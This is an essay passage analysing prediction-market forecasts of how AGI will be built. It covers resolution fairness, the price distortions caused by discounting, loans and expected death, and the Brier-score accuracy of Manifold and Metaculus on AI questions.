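The creator of the market with 20 options promised not to bet on it, because they would make the final decision on ambiguous answers. King made no such promise in the description of the LLM market. A label beside one of King's comments on Manifold indicates that King held YES shares when editing the description to rule out Mira's loophole. That edit made a YES resolution less likely, which worked against King's own bet, but traders have to trust that later decisions will be as fair.

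A judge with no stake can still struggle to apply an ordinary word. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in January 2026 that Polymarket traders had bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that some people called a suit and others didn't, and the users who vote on Polymarket's resolutions switched sides several times before settling on no. "Transformer" is at least as hard to define as "suit", and the first AGI's design may be secret.

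### What waiting does to a price

A trader who has to wait for a payment could have used the mana for other bets in the meantime. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that LLMs can reach AGI, and expects King's market to pay in 4 years if the answer is yes and in 14 years if it is no. The trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If *x* is the price of a YES share, the present value of each mana spent is:

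YES: 0.6 ÷ (1.05⁴ × *x*)

NO: 0.4 ÷ (1.05¹⁴ × (1 − *x*))

The two sides are equally attractive when these values are equal, so

*x* ÷ (1 − *x*) = (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 1.63 ≈ 2.44

and *x* is 2.44 ÷ 3.44, or about 71%. Only the ten-year difference between the two waits affects the result. The same formula can be run backwards. With these waiting times, King's June 2025 price of 74% would correspond to a true probability of about 64%.

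Neither side is worth buying at 71%. A YES share is worth 0.49 mana today and a NO share 0.20, so this trader should buy YES only below 49% and NO only when YES costs more than 80%. The price would settle near 71% if traders had to bet on one side. Since they can choose not to bet, it could remain anywhere between 49% and 80% for years without anyone correcting it.

Discounting works differently when a yes and a no pay at the same time. A Manifold user called Brad explains in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* that it then pushes prices towards 50%. If Barnett's question were a Manifold market that paid in ten years, a trader who believed the 95% and wanted a return of 5% a year would stop buying YES at 58%. Forecasting on Metaculus doesn't tie up any money, so the median there can stay high when a Manifold price could not. Discounting can't explain the price in the wager's market, because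 with so little time left the same trader would keep buying until it reached about 95%.

### Loans and interest

Manifold introduced loans partly to encourage long-term bets. According to Brad, each day it lends a trader 1% of the mana still locked in a bet, and it collects the debt when the market resolves. The trader has 63% of the stake back after 100 days and 97% after a year.

Brad thinks the loans don't help much. In his example, a very impatient trader, who discounts the future by 1% a day, bets 100 mana on a fair coin flip that pays in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana without the loans and −6.6 with them. But a week is too short for the loans to matter. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a reply to Brad, points out that the loans limit how long mana stays locked, however long the market runs. That limit, one divided by the daily rate, is 100 days here.

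However, even unlimited free loans would not remove the bias in the example with waits of 4 and 14 years. YES and NO buyers receive the same loans per mana staked and repay them when the market resolves, so the two sides are still equally attractive at 71%. The loans only narrow the range of prices that nobody bothers to correct. If Manifold immediately lent back the whole stake, the trader would gain by buying YES at any price below 71% and NO at any price above it, so the price would settle near 71% rather than at the trader's own estimate of 60%.

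Under the latest archived version of Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a trader's total loans can't exceed their net worth unless they pay for a higher subscription, and loans on one market can't exceed 5% of their net worth. Once a trader reaches the limit, long-term bets again tie up mana that could earn more elsewhere. One such trader complained of seeing a return of more than 5% in a three-year market and having "no way to invest".

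Traders with a subscription can also take out margin loans, but these cost 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year, which is far too expensive for a bet that might take 14 years to resolve. The loans are available only for actively traded markets, which may exclude the one on robotic AGI.

Brad would prefer interest, because it pays people to wait. Manifold began paying 5% annual interest on open positions in January 2026, which would have roughly offset the discount in the example. It soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. The current rules make long bets less costly for traders who can still borrow, but they don't correct the bias that arises when a yes bet pays out ten years before a no bet.

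A commenter on the reply to Brad thought discounting was a minor problem compared with the lack of feedback, and wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029. On this view, people avoid distant questions because they may never find out whether they were right, so these markets would be neglected even without discounting.

### Traders who don't expect to survive

King's description also warns about traders who expect AI to kill them. Suppose the trader in the example puts the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before the market pays out at 30% if LLMs can reach AGI and 5% if they can't. The odds then have to be multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, the ratio of the two chances of survival.

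| What the trader takes into account | Price at which YES and NO are equally attractive |
|---|---|
| Only the 60% probability | 60% |
| Waiting 4 years for a yes or 14 for a no | 71% |
| Waiting, with unlimited free loans | 71% |
| The risk of death | 53% |
| Waiting and the risk of death | 64% |

Waiting and the risk of death push this price in opposite directions, but their effects would cancel out only by chance. Nobody can correct the price precisely without knowing how patient and how worried the traders are.

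These biases should be much weaker in the market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer. Both answers pay out when AGI arrives, so a trader has to survive the same event to collect on either one. Some bias remains if traders think a transformer AGI would come sooner or be more dangerous than another kind.

### How accurate have the two sites been?

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

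In 2023 Metaculus staff analyzed the site's 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 users had made forecasts. The community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about that score by giving every question either 71% or 29%. The community clearly did better than chance, but fell far short of the accuracy that forecasts of 95% or 98% imply.

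*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* found a worse score for AI questions, 0.237, than for questions on all subjects, 0.126. Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from only a small subset of its AI questions. Its forecasters did better on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities, with an average error of 0.096 on a similar scale, against 0.172 for treating every possible answer as equally likely. This result is more encouraging for forecasts of when AGI will arrive than of how it will work.

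The largest sample for Manifold comes from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, which covers 4,215 resolved AI markets. It reports skill scores, which measure improvement over always forecasting the share of markets that resolved yes. That share was about 32%, which gives a baseline Brier score of 0.22. The table converts the skill scores back into Brier scores.

| Forecasts | Number of questions | Brier score |
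|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI questions | 64 | 0.207 |
| Manifold, AI markets, three days after opening | 4,215 | 0.18 |
| Manifold, AI markets, halfway to resolution | 4,215 | 0.15 |
| Manifold, AI markets, three days before resolution | 4,215 | 0.08 |

The rows for Manifold show how much easier forecasting gets as the answer approaches, but not that Manifold beats Metaculus, because the questions were different. Across all subjects, new markets that took about a year to resolve gave almost no information beyond the average rate of yes answers. New markets also overestimated the chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points, partly because thousands of them were about New Year's resolutions, which people mostly failed to keep.

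The author recommended looking for at least 350 mana of trading, but the robotic AGI market had 140. The results are provisional, because a commenter pointed out that the study had filtered markets by facts nobody could know in advance, such as the final number of traders. The author accepted the criticism and decided to take the post down.

Comparisons on identical questions are fairer. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* used 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. However, the author worked for Metaculus, many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine, and Metaculus usually had far more forecasters. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports that in a forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten, Manifold did worse than a simple average of predictions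 from the same number of people.

*Calibration City*, a larger comparison by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, found a smaller difference using 931 linked markets on Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket. No site was best at everything, but Metaculus did best on scientific topics. This is a modest reason to trust Metaculus's 98% more than Manifold's 64%.

### Do these scores apply to the first AGI?

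Very few forecasts have been open long enough to show how well people predict distant events. When Metaculus had about 1,700 resolved yes-or-no questions, only eight had forecasts made five years before they resolved. Those community predictions had an average score of 0.278, worse than always saying 50%. Eight questions are too few to show that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but they give no reason to trust it.

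One-year AI forecasts have been more accurate. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People can forecast next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, so those who do it well may still be poor at predicting which architecture will be in use in 2040.

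More trading might improve accuracy on long-running questions. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) analyzed thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher volume went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Most of the first-AGI markets are long-running and have very little volume. Asterisk also judged the existing real-money AI markets too low in quality to inform decisions, partly because many cover only a week and rely on a user-voted leaderboard.

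Ryan Kidd, who gave $2,000 to wasabipesto's project, worried that short-term markets that have already resolved might not be representative of long-range AI questions. Wasabipesto agreed that past performance might not carry over. Metaculus similarly warned that its own record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question.

Even the arrival of AGI won't test these probabilities very well. Calibration has to be measured across many forecasts, and nearly all the questions about the first AGI depend on the same event. If the first AGI is a transformer, the forecasts for transformers, deep learning and LLMs will probably all look good, although forecasters will have been right about only one system. That single result also couldn't show whether 60% or 95% was the better forecast for deep learning, because both forecasts favored it.

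### Is a flawed number better than none?

Alexander thinks public probabilities are useful even when nobody acts on them. In January 2026 he wrote that a 20% chance of Iran's supreme leader losing power that month helped him judge how important the country's protests were. He also listed "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" as one of the questions that important disagreements depend on but the big real-money sites don't cover. But he admitted that prediction markets had so far brought only small benefits, not the transformation he had hoped for.

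The best reason to publish a flawed probability is that other people can find the flaws. Anyone can add up three prices and get 155%, or notice that two sites' probabilities for the same wager differ by 34 points. Someone who says only that LLMs are a dead end may be making the same mistakes, but nobody can check, and they can later claim to have meant almost anything. Dated probabilities with written criteria also show when people changed their minds.

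This argument shows that forecasters should publish their numbers, but it doesn't show that readers should prefer those numbers to other evidence. The 31% price for robotic AGI came from eight people who had traded 140 mana in total, so it is less precise than it looks. A researcher who explains why a particular design can't learn from experience may be a better guide, even without giving a probability.
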